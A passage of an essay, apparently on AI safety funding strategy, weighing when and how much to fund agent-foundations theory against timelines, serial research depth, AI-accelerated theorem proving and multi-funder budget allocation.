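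The first three mostly support other kinds of work. Nearsightedness matters little for money, advocates and political influence, because people can redirect them to whatever problem proves most important. Ord made some exceptions for early research, such as work that shows whether a risk is credible or gives a movement something concrete to rally around. But the main reason to start a theory early for its own sake is serial depth, the factor he was least sure about. He didn't know how many years ahead such work has to begin, though the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

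Ord's 2014 essay also recommended a schedule, with more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. That first decade ended in 2024, and Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, less than half as far away as the survey's date was in 2014. Someone who agreed with the essay then should be much more willing to fund direct research now.

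### Waiting for a signal

Delaney noted that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, because people who prepared for early AI and were wrong about the timing still have time to make a new plan. This supports James's advice, in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, to put off slow projects.

A slowdown, unlike a pause, might be hard to recognise. A funder who started a theory programme when the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and closed it when the project moved them earlier again, would have funded less than a year of research that needed ten years.

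Theorists can reply that their work falls under Delaney's exception for steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a theory needs 200 person-years, and its ten hardest steps take a year each and must be done in order. Twenty people would need at least ten years, and so would two hundred, even though that is only one year of work per person. A funder who waits for a pause and then hires everyone available would get very little for the extra money.

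Agent theory probably has steps like these. Someone has to define correction before anyone can prove that an agent will keep accepting it, and the definition may need an account of what the agent would have done without the correction. New theorists also tend to start their own lines of research instead of taking over part of an existing one. More lines make it more likely that one succeeds, but each still takes a minimum amount of time.

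### What five years of delay costs

The harm from waiting depends on how long a programme takes compared with the time available. The table shows what happens if AI arrives in 2038, twelve years from now, and a funder waits until 2031 to begin.

| Length of programme | Ready if it starts in 2026 | Ready if it starts in 2031 | Cost of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2031 | 2036 | Five of the seven years in which people could have used it |
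| 10 years | 2036 | 2041 | Everything |
| 15 years | 2041 | 2046 | Nothing, because it was too late anyway |

The delay is fatal only to programmes that need between seven and twelve years. (Unfinished theory may be worth something, as Nesov argues, and in that case the fifteen-year programme loses too. It would be 80% complete in 2038 if it started now and 47% complete if it started in 2031.)

Nobody knows the date, however, so the next table uses Ord's distribution. Values between his published figures are straight-line estimates. The last column shows how much more valuable the later work must be to make up for the greater risk of finishing late.

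| Length of programme | In time if it starts now | In time if it starts in five years | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 80% | 59% | 37% |
| 10 years | 59% | 49% | 20% |
| 15 years | 49% | 46% | 5% |

The longest programme loses the least from a five-year delay. It helps only if AI arrives after 2041, and in most of those futures on Ord's distribution, AI arrives late enough that the programme would still finish in time if it started five years later. Straight-line interpolation exaggerates this because it spreads 40% of the probability evenly over the 88 years after 2038, though more of it probably falls near the start of that period.

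Ord's "less than a tenth" suggests how much later work might improve. If research became ten times as valuable over the 26 years to 2040, at a steady rate, each year of waiting would add about 9% to its value and five years would add 56%, enough to justify waiting in every row. But agent theorists say their work depends less than most on what future AI looks like. If its value only tripled over that period, five years would add 24%. It would then be better to start the five-year programme now, and waiting would be only slightly better for the ten-year one.

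So nearsightedness is a stronger argument against starting theory now than theorists usually admit, at least for anyone who shares Ord's wide range of dates. Serial depth alone isn't enough to refute it. Theorists need to show that their work is general enough to avoid most of the penalty, or that putting it off would set it back by more than five years.

### How long earlier theories took

Logical induction is the clearest case of agent theorists solving a problem they set themselves. Philosophers had been discussing uncertainty about mathematics since at least the 1960s. Soares and Fallenstein put the problem on MIRI's agenda in 2014, and MIRI published logical induction in September 2016. A small group working full-time needed about two years, though it built on decades of earlier thought.

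In the ten years since the logical induction paper, other theorists have built on it, but no AI company is publicly known to have used it to design or check a system. The paper's algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its lead time from theorem to use is therefore at least ten years.

Logical induction is also a favorable example, because it is one of the problems theorists solved. Corrigibility was on the same agenda and still has no generally accepted solution. Averaging the time spent on only the solved problems would make theory look much faster than it is.

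Turing's theory of computation, Altair's favourite precedent, took twenty years to go from a question in logic to a working machine. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement follows logically from a set of axioms. Turing proved in 1936 that there isn't one, and in doing so described a single machine that could carry out any computation. In 1948 a computer in Manchester became the first to run a program stored in its own memory. Governments had paid for a great deal of electronics during the Second World War, and the engineers might have reached the same design without Turing's theorem.

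Compressed sensing is a more recent example. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* describes how several researchers found in the mid-2000s that they could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary. The method now makes MRI scans much shorter. US regulators cleared commercial MRI software based on it in 2017, about a decade after the theory. The researchers had advantages that agent theorists lack. The scanners already existed, anyone could compare images from fast and slow scans, and hospitals badly wanted shorter scans.

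Three cases are too few to estimate an average, and two of them are famous because they were useful. Still, if even successful theories typically take a decade to go from theorem to use, a theory that people can use by 2038 needs its main results by about 2028. A funder who waits until 2031 would then be counting on AI arriving in the 2040s or on someone finding a way to put theory to use faster.

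### Keeping enough people to restart

The tables assume that in 2031 a funder can hire theorists as good as today's. If nearly everyone has left the field by then, finding and training new people might take three years. Waiting five years would then delay the result by eight. The improvement needed to justify waiting would rise from 37% to 62% for a five-year programme, but only from 20% to 24% for a ten-year one.

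Newcomers can't easily learn the field's tacit knowledge from papers. This includes which approaches people tried and dropped without publishing, and which problems are harder than they look. Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge agent theory would lose if work on it paused. The subject didn't end when MIRI parted with its theorists in 2024, since some of them carried on elsewhere, but a researcher who takes a different job for five years may not come back.

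AI has recently made the written part of a field easier to recover. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math announced in November 2026 that its AI had turned the whole proof into a form that a computer can check, and had found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. An AI could presumably do the same for agent theory's much smaller literature in very little time, but it couldn't recover ideas that researchers dropped and never wrote down.

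The history of neural networks shows how little it can cost to keep research on a subject going. Neural networks were out of fashion in 2004, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to fund a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton. By 2012 there was enough data and computing power for Hinton and two of his students to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the industry soon adopted neural networks too. But Hinton's group could run its networks and see whether they improved, which agent theorists mostly can't do with their ideas.

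This supports something between full funding and waiting. A few experienced people can preserve most of the option to expand later if they keep working, write down what failed and occasionally teach a student. They can also work through some of the steps that can't be rushed.

### AI is much faster at proving theorems

All of those lead times come from before AI could do research-level mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of the computing power behind ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than a general proof.

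OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said which ones the model failed to solve. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI turned to open problems after its models had saturated its existing benchmarks. Even FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which the best AI scored about 5% in July 2025, was almost saturated by September 2026.

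OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers the day after they came out because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By different counts, between a third and 42% of the results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Checking proofs has sped up as well, so a theorist with a long proof no longer has to expect years of doubt about whether it is correct. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a computer-checked version appeared only in November 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

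But people can't always use a correct proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean with the announcement, and Nautilus puts the solution at roughly 250,000 pages. Engineers who want to apply a theorem about agents have to know what it assumes and whether their system meets those assumptions, and a proof that long might not help them find out.

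### Choosing what to prove

People had already stated the problems in OpenAI's October release, many of them decades ago, but agent theorists often have to find the right definition before they have a statement to give the AI. After that, the theorem may be fairly easy to prove. David Bessis gives an example from ordinary mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), where he says one of his best theorems is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. Logical induction was similar in that the theorists first had to find a requirement strong enough to be interesting and weak enough for some algorithm to meet.

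Mathematicians who are adjusting to AI make the same distinction. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists choosing the problem, creating concepts and organising a theory among the things people still contribute to a paper. The mathematician Terence Tao said in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Mathematicians have an interest in believing that their remaining skills are the important ones, so their opinion doesn't settle what AI can do.

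One October result suggests that AI can be inventive about concepts when it has a fixed goal. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition, where a person might have spent years looking for one. The proof relies on two other results from the same release that nobody has confirmed. The model also had an exact statement to prove, which somebody trying to define corrigibility lacks.

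Formal checking helps less with definitions. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Experts could find the mismatch because they had a paper and a famous problem to compare the code with, but agent theory often has no agreed statement that code could be checked against.

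AI has done much worse at research without a fixed target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of API credit and extra money for computing, and they did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

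The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Automated reviews identified many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

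Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work, and developers have since released stronger models. But agent theorists need the skills these agents lacked, above all the ability to recognise that an approach has failed and start again. They usually can't run an experiment to find out whether an approach has failed, so AI may take longer to become good at agent theory than at machine learning.

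### A shorter but uneven lead time

How much AI shortens theory's lead time depends on how much of the work is proof. Suppose a programme needs eight years to find the right definitions and four to prove things about them. If AI speeds up only the proofs tenfold, the programme takes 8.4 years instead of twelve. Under Ord's distribution, that raises its chance of finishing in time from 50% to about 65%. If AI also doubles the speed of finding definitions, the programme takes 4.4 years. If AI speeds up everything tenfold, it takes 1.2 years.

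Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests another way to save time. How much research people can usefully do in parallel depends partly on how well they can divide a project, coordinate the parts and combine the results, and teams of AI agents may be good at this. A team could work out the consequences of fifty candidate definitions at the same time, and theorists would learn within weeks which ones lead to absurd results. That would shorten each step, but the steps would still have to happen in order.

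These improvements reduce how much time is lost by waiting, but mainly for proofs. If proofs become ten times as fast, a theorist who spends the next four years proving theorems about existing definitions will have saved less than five months of later work. If she spends them finding a better definition, and AI never learns to help with that, she will have saved all four years. The better AI becomes at choosing definitions, the less time she will save by starting now.

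Researchers could use Kirgis and colleagues' method to test how good AI is at finding new definitions. A theorist who has found a new definition but not yet published it would give an AI only the confusion she started from, then judge whether its answer is as good as hers. If AI models began to pass this test regularly, it would be reasonable to postpone most of the work. Until then, a funder who waits for a slowdown is betting that AI will acquire a skill it clearly lacked in the summer of 2026.

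## What share of people and money the argument supports

Perhaps twenty people work full-time on agent theory, about 3% of everyone in technical AI safety. Whether that is too few depends on how much weight the possibility that AI arrives late deserves, and on how much of the work for that case should be theory.

The figure of twenty is a guess. The 2025 count of 620 full-time technical AI safety workers includes only eight in active agent theory groups: five at Dovetail Research (which Altair runs), two at Kosoy's group CORAL, and one at Orthogonal. But the count mostly covers organisations, so it leaves out theorists such as Demski and Wentworth, and it predates AIXI Labs.

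*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, names eight people under agent foundations, most of them from Dovetail, but doesn't estimate how many people work on it in total. Its estimates for six neighbouring strands, including corrigibility and Kosoy's work, add up to between 8 and 53 full-time workers. The true figure is probably well below 53, because some people appear under more than one strand and the survey's usual range of "1-10" can refer to a very small group. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) used that range for Altair's group, he replied that the average for the year was about two.

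These surveys are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and a reader from one of the organisations covered complained that three of the paper titles listed for that organisation seemed to be made up. The total of 620 is also uncertain, because it includes only 85 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Arb Research puts more than 500 people "in some sense" on adjusting models' behaviour through training, mostly at AI companies. If they all count as safety researchers, theory's share falls below 2%.

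### Who pays for theory

Theory's share of the money is probably smaller than its share of the people, because theorists need little computing power. If a theorist costs half as much as another safety researcher, 20 theorists in a field of 620 researchers receive about 1.6% of the money. If each theorist costs $150,000 a year, which is also a guess, the 20 cost $3 million a year.

Governments have recently become important funders of alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund backed by fifteen other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

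Little of this seems to be aimed at agent theory, although the fund welcomes mathematicians. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners. One is building an AI with as little agency as possible, another is applying the economics of incentives to AI, and the third is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. The economics project comes closest to agent theory, but it concerns the rules around AI systems more than how an agent should reason. The fund also has a category for learning theory, which UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes as the study of how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations.

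The announcement doesn't include the amount that went to work on idealized agents. The average grant was about £450,000, so two such projects would have received about 3% of the fund. Theorists who missed the first round may have to wait a long time for another. In February 2026 AISI expected to open one that summer, but according to the project's page, a similar programme is now unlikely this year.

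Coefficient Giving spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a newsletter that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The estimate doesn't separate theory from other work.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists four funders for Kosoy's programme, all among the best known in AI safety: Coefficient Giving, ARIA, AISI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce threats to humanity's survival. It doesn't give amounts, but it estimates that the programme has three full-time workers. The survey lists the Long-Term Future Fund, another philanthropic fund, as a supporter of research on using AI to supervise other AI.

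Theorists can also look for funding in neighbouring subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) gave $500,000 over 2021 to 2025 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on decision theory and game theory for cooperation between AI systems. CIFAR, the Canadian institute that funded Hinton's group, gave one of its alignment awards to a project on game-theoretic safety guarantees.

### From weights to a budget

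Most of the tables so far compare single projects. To set a budget, a funder also needs to know how quickly returns diminish as an option gets more money.

If returns are linear, the thousandth dollar does as much good as the first, so all the money should go to the best option. In the first section's table of made-up numbers, theory has an expected value of 8.6 and experiments 7.6, so a funder with linear returns would put everything into theory. A small change in the estimates could move the whole budget to experiments.

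Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns lead to a more moderate rule, which gives each option a share of the money equal to its share of the total weight. Suppose spending x on an option with weight w is worth w × ln(x), so one more dollar adds w/x. The best budget makes w/x equal for all options, because otherwise moving a dollar to an option with a higher w/x would do more good. Spending is therefore proportional to weight, and theory would get 8.6 / (8.6 + 7.6), or 53%.

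Theory's share depends on how finely the funder divides the alternatives, even if theory's own expected value stays the same. Recruitment had an expected value of 9.0 in a later version of the table, and including it reduces theory's share to 34%. If the funder also splits experiments into interpretability and AI control, and gives each a value of 7.6, theory's share drops to 26%.

A safer method is to divide the total weight first between periods and then between kinds of work. Splitting experiments into two categories then splits only the weight given to experiments and does not change theory's share.

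### A worked example

The share of decision importance that Levin assigns to each period can serve as that period's weight, with or without his adjustment for leverage. Suppose theory helps only with decisions made after a certain year and should get one fifth of the effort aimed at those decisions.

| When theory starts to pay | Theory's share with leverage | Theory's share without leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
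| After 2036 | 13% × 1/5 = 2.6% | 40% × 1/5 = 8% |
| After 2032 | 32% × 1/5 = 6.4% | 60% × 1/5 = 12% |

If everyone in a field of 620 people cost the same, these shares would be 16, 50, 40 and 74 theorists. The lowest is slightly below the present number of theorists, and the highest is nearly four times that number. Agent theory now gets about 1.6% of the money, which is less than any of the four shares.

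The disputes over when theory will be usable and whether early work has more leverage affect theory's share about equally. Making theory usable by 2032, four years earlier, multiplies its share by about 2.5 if the funder accepts Levin's leverage figures. Rejecting those figures triples the share if theory becomes usable only after 2036.

New evidence about timelines also changes the shares. If decisions before 2029 have 30% of the importance instead of 15%, and the other periods are scaled down in proportion, the shares change to 1.6% and 6.6% for theory that becomes useful after 2036, and to 4% and 10% for theory that becomes useful after 2032.

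None of this explains why theory should get a fifth of the late effort. Every figure in the table is proportional to that share, so someone who thinks it should be a twentieth would have to divide them all by four.

One way to reach a fifth is to assume that a successful theory would deserve as much effort as all other preparations for late AI combined, and that it has a 1 in 4 chance of succeeding. Theory then gets a weight of 0.25 against 1 for everything else, and 0.25 / 1.25 is one fifth. If the chance is 1 in 20, theory's share of late effort falls to just under 5%. The dispute over MIRI's record bears on this chance, so it affects the budget as much as the dispute over timelines does.

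Theorists now make up 3.2% of the field. Under Levin's leverage-adjusted weights, that equals about a quarter of all the effort for the years after 2036. Someone who accepts those weights, and thinks theory should be less than a quarter of the preparation for those years, has no reason to want more theorists. Under the unadjusted weights, 3.2% of the field is only 8% of the effort for those years, and anyone who thinks theory deserves more than that should want more theorists.

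### When work helps in both periods

The example assumes that each kind of work helps in only one period. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI to stay useful if AI comes late, which could reduce theory's share or leave it unchanged.

Suppose that if AI arrives late, a dollar spent on early work does as much good as 20 cents spent on work aimed at late arrival. (The made-up table has the same ratio, since late arrival makes experiments worth 4 and theory worth 20.) The funder can then count part of the early budget toward late arrival, and needs less for work that helps only there. If k is the fraction that carries over, the share left for late work is

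1 − (weight of early arrival) / (1 − k)

With 60% of the weight on early arrival and k = 0.2, late work's share is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%, down from 40%. Theory gets a fifth of that share, so it falls from 8% to 5% of the total. At k = 0.4, early work covers late arrival well enough that late work should get nothing. With Levin's leverage adjustment, late work's share falls to zero once k reaches 0.13.

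But the formula applies only if early and late work are ways of solving the same problem. If theory addresses a separate part of the problem, it keeps its full 8% however useful experiments turn out to be in 2040, because the money for those experiments would come only from other kinds of late work.

Theory's share depends heavily on whether experimenters will eventually solve the theorists' problems with their own methods. A prosaic researcher who expects that they will can reasonably give theory almost nothing, even if she thinks AI will arrive late.

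Theory may also help if AI arrives early, as Nesov argues. Suppose it deserves 2% of the effort aimed at earlier decisions, a tenth of its share for later ones, in line with Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten. For theory that is fully useful only after 2036, this raises the leverage-adjusted share from 2.6% to 4.3% and the unadjusted share from 8% to 9.2%. The argument about handing theory over to AI researchers therefore matters most to people who focus on early arrival, because more of their budget goes to that case.

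### From the field's share to one funder's

These percentages describe the whole field, and a single funder should rarely copy them. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* likewise treats the right mix of near-term and long-term work as something a community should achieve together. Each funder should look at what the others are doing and pay for what is missing.

Suppose other funders spend $90 million on technical safety, including $3 million on theory, and a new funder has $10 million. The table shows how much the new funder should give to theory for three of the targets above.

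| Target for the whole field | Total for theory | The new funder's contribution | Share of its own budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% | $2.6 million | Nothing | 0% |
| 8% | $8 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 12% | $12 million | $9 million | 90% |

A funder that raises its target for theory's share of total funding from 2.6% to 12% goes from giving theory nothing to giving it nearly everything. So a specialist donor can be right to put most of its money into theory even if theory deserves only a small part of the total. AISI took a similar approach when it set up its fund, deliberately choosing areas that it thinks the safety community underrates, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*.

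The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. Going from 20 theorists to 50 requires 30 more people who can do original work on badly defined mathematical problems. If funders can find only ten, the rest of the money would do more good elsewhere, or could pay to train students. But hiring a mathematician who would be a poor experimenter can make sense even when theory already has its share.

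AISI's first funding round suggests that many researchers will apply if someone offers money. It received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and funded 60. But presumably few of the applicants have spent years on agent theory, and the number of applications doesn't show how many were good.

Assuming logarithmic returns is also misleading for a field that needs a minimum size. In an earlier example, a usable theory needed at least 500 person-years of work, and theorists had done 130. The 2.6% share funds sixteen theorists, who would bring the total to 290 after ten years, when the theory is supposed to start being useful. Fifty theorists would bring it to 630. If there is such a minimum, a funder who wants theory to be ready within ten years should help the field grow to at least 37 people, which is 6% of 620.

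Funding a handful of theorists could still be good value because it keeps open the option to expand later, but a funder shouldn't expect so few people to finish the theory. The worst choice is a middle level of funding that employs twenty people indefinitely with no plan for making their work usable.

### Whether theory is a hedge

Some supporters might want a larger share for theory than the formula gives because they see it as a hedge. Theory is a hedge in the strict sense only if it does most of its good in futures where other safety work fails.

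A bet on late AI doesn't automatically work as insurance, which should help most when things go badly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* implies a 45% risk of catastrophe if AI arrives in 2027 and 27% if it arrives in 2045. Suppose those risks hold for early and late AI, and that AI has a 40% chance of being late. AI is then late in only 29% of the futures where safety work fails, and in 47% of those where it succeeds. If theory is useful whenever AI is late, it is useful mostly when things are already going well.

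The result changes if AI is late because it needs a new design. In an earlier example, there was a 30% chance that AI needs a new design, and the chance of late arrival was 80% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Suppose also that today's safety methods fail 60% of the time on a new design and 30% of the time otherwise.

| | Chance that AI is late, if other safety work fails | Chance that AI is late, if it succeeds |
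| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra years make AI safer | 29% | 47% |
| A new design causes both the delay and the failures | 53% | 40% |

In the second row, theory is a hedge, because the change that delays AI also makes the experimenters' methods less reliable.

A small group of theorists uses this reasoning explicitly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* calls their research "High-Actuation Spaces" and describes it as a response to the possibility that later AI won't run on the same kind of computation as today's. Two current methods would then stop working: probes, which read information from inside a network, and steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The group wants to identify a system's goals in a way that doesn't depend on how the system works inside.

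Agent theory can still fail for the same reasons as other safety work. If companies are racing too fast to use the safety methods they have, they probably won't use a theorem either. A very fast takeoff would leave little time for experiments or for turning theory into a method. So theory is at best a hedge against one kind of failure, where people try to make AI safe but their methods don't suit the AI that arrives. It also has to still apply after AI designs change, which nobody can test yet.

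A stall in AI progress could also shrink the budgets of donors with money in AI companies. A funder who wants to insure against this could set aside ten years of support now, in investments that don't depend on AI. The funder would give up some growth if AI companies do well.

Even if agent theory is a true hedge, it shouldn't get extra people or money for being one. A donor who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe should value theory by the disasters it would prevent and other work wouldn't. Such disasters are more likely if other methods tend to fail when AI is late, so theory's expected value is higher. That value already includes the benefit of hedging, so adding extra for the hedge would count the same benefit twice.

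### How fast to spend

A funder who has settled on a share of the budget still has to decide how much to spend this year. In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to answer that question for AI safety as a whole.

In the model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion at the time. Each year the funder can spend some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence build up, but both can lose value, for example when AI changes or when a different company takes the lead. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how well prepared people are when AGI arrives.

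In the model, the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. A little more preparation helps a great deal in the middle of the curve, but hardly at all near the bottom or the top. The model then calculates the spending plan that gives the best chance of success across all possible arrival dates.

The table shows roughly how much of its capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. For the hard case, Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

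| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of capital a year, so the best plan in every case was to spend more. With medium difficulty and a 2030 median, the best plan did 39% better than spending 4% of capital every year, but in the hard case with a 2050 median it did less than 2% better.

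The model has a single stock of research, so it can't divide money between theory and experiments, but some of its results still bear on theory. Cook and Corlouer tried making research more serial, so that progress became more expensive as the field narrowed to a few problems that only a few people could solve. They expected spending under the best plan to be slower than in the standard case, but it was faster. Spending was also faster when research was easy to divide among many people, so they regarded the serial result as a puzzle to investigate.

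They also looked for cases where a funder who expects AGI around 2030 should still save for a later date. In the model, saving was only occasionally the better choice. The chance of success had to be low at first but rise steeply once preparation reached a level achievable within a few decades. Other catastrophes had to be unlikely in the meantime, and influence had to be either unimportant or slow to become more expensive.

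The condition about steep improvement fits many theorists' belief that today's methods have little chance with superintelligence and that a proper theory would change this dramatically. But the model implies saving money for the later date, while theorists want to spend it now on work that takes years. These positions are compatible only if the later steps in developing a theory depend on starting the early ones soon.

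A budget too small to reach the steep part of the curve has a similar effect. When Cook and Corlouer cut the starting capital to a tenth, the funder saved until it could afford to reach it. This is a reason to delay funding a small field with a minimum useful size until there is enough money for a serious programme, unless a small programme preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The economist Phil Trammell, who studies when philanthropists should spend, thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. But he found mistakes he considered serious enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending money after a last-minute warning that AGI is close seemed to depend on whether the model used dollars or millions of dollars as its unit. Cook replied that this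 mistake didn't affect the main results, which assumed no spending after a warning.

Other readers found the conclusion itself suspicious. One thought it would be a terrible idea to lower the standard for grants enough to spend that much, perhaps because good projects are limited or because funders would get a reputation for wasting money. In the model, there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. This describes agent theory poorly, because a funder could run out of qualified people after a few million dollars.

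### When there are several funders

Trammell objected more generally to assuming a single funder. If a donor controls only part of the money, the best plan depends on what other donors do, and what they do may depend on the donor's plan. The problem is then a game, which soon becomes too complicated to solve as it gets more realistic. Cook thought one funder was a good enough approximation, because people who fund work on AI risk share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe.

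Donors who all want to prevent a catastrophe can still disagree about how much theory to fund, because their timelines can be very different. Suppose two funders have $50 million each and know each other's plans. The first accepts the highest figure in the worked example and wants 12% of the combined money to go to theory. The second accepts the lowest and wants 2.6%. The first gives theory $12 million and the second gives it nothing, so theory gets 12% of the combined money, although the average of the shares they want is about 7%.

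Now suppose the enthusiast has only $2 million and the sceptic has $98 million. The sceptic wants theory to have $2.6 million in total. If the enthusiast gives it $2 million, the sceptic adds only $0.6 million, and if the enthusiast gives it nothing, the sceptic pays the full $2.6 million. Theory gets the same amount either way, so the enthusiast's grant in effect pays for whatever the sceptic funds with the money saved.

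Real funders don't adjust so precisely, and often learn about each other's grants months later. But a small donor should still ask whether a theorist would get the money from somebody else. The donor makes the most difference by funding people whom larger funders never considered or turned down without good reason.

Funders can avoid much of this by pooling their money. The sixteen backers of AISI's fund share one set of applications and one panel of reviewers, so they don't have to guess which projects the others will support. They would still have to agree on how much to give to theory. A donor with longer timelines than the rest could offer extra money for theory on condition that the others don't reduce their contributions to it.
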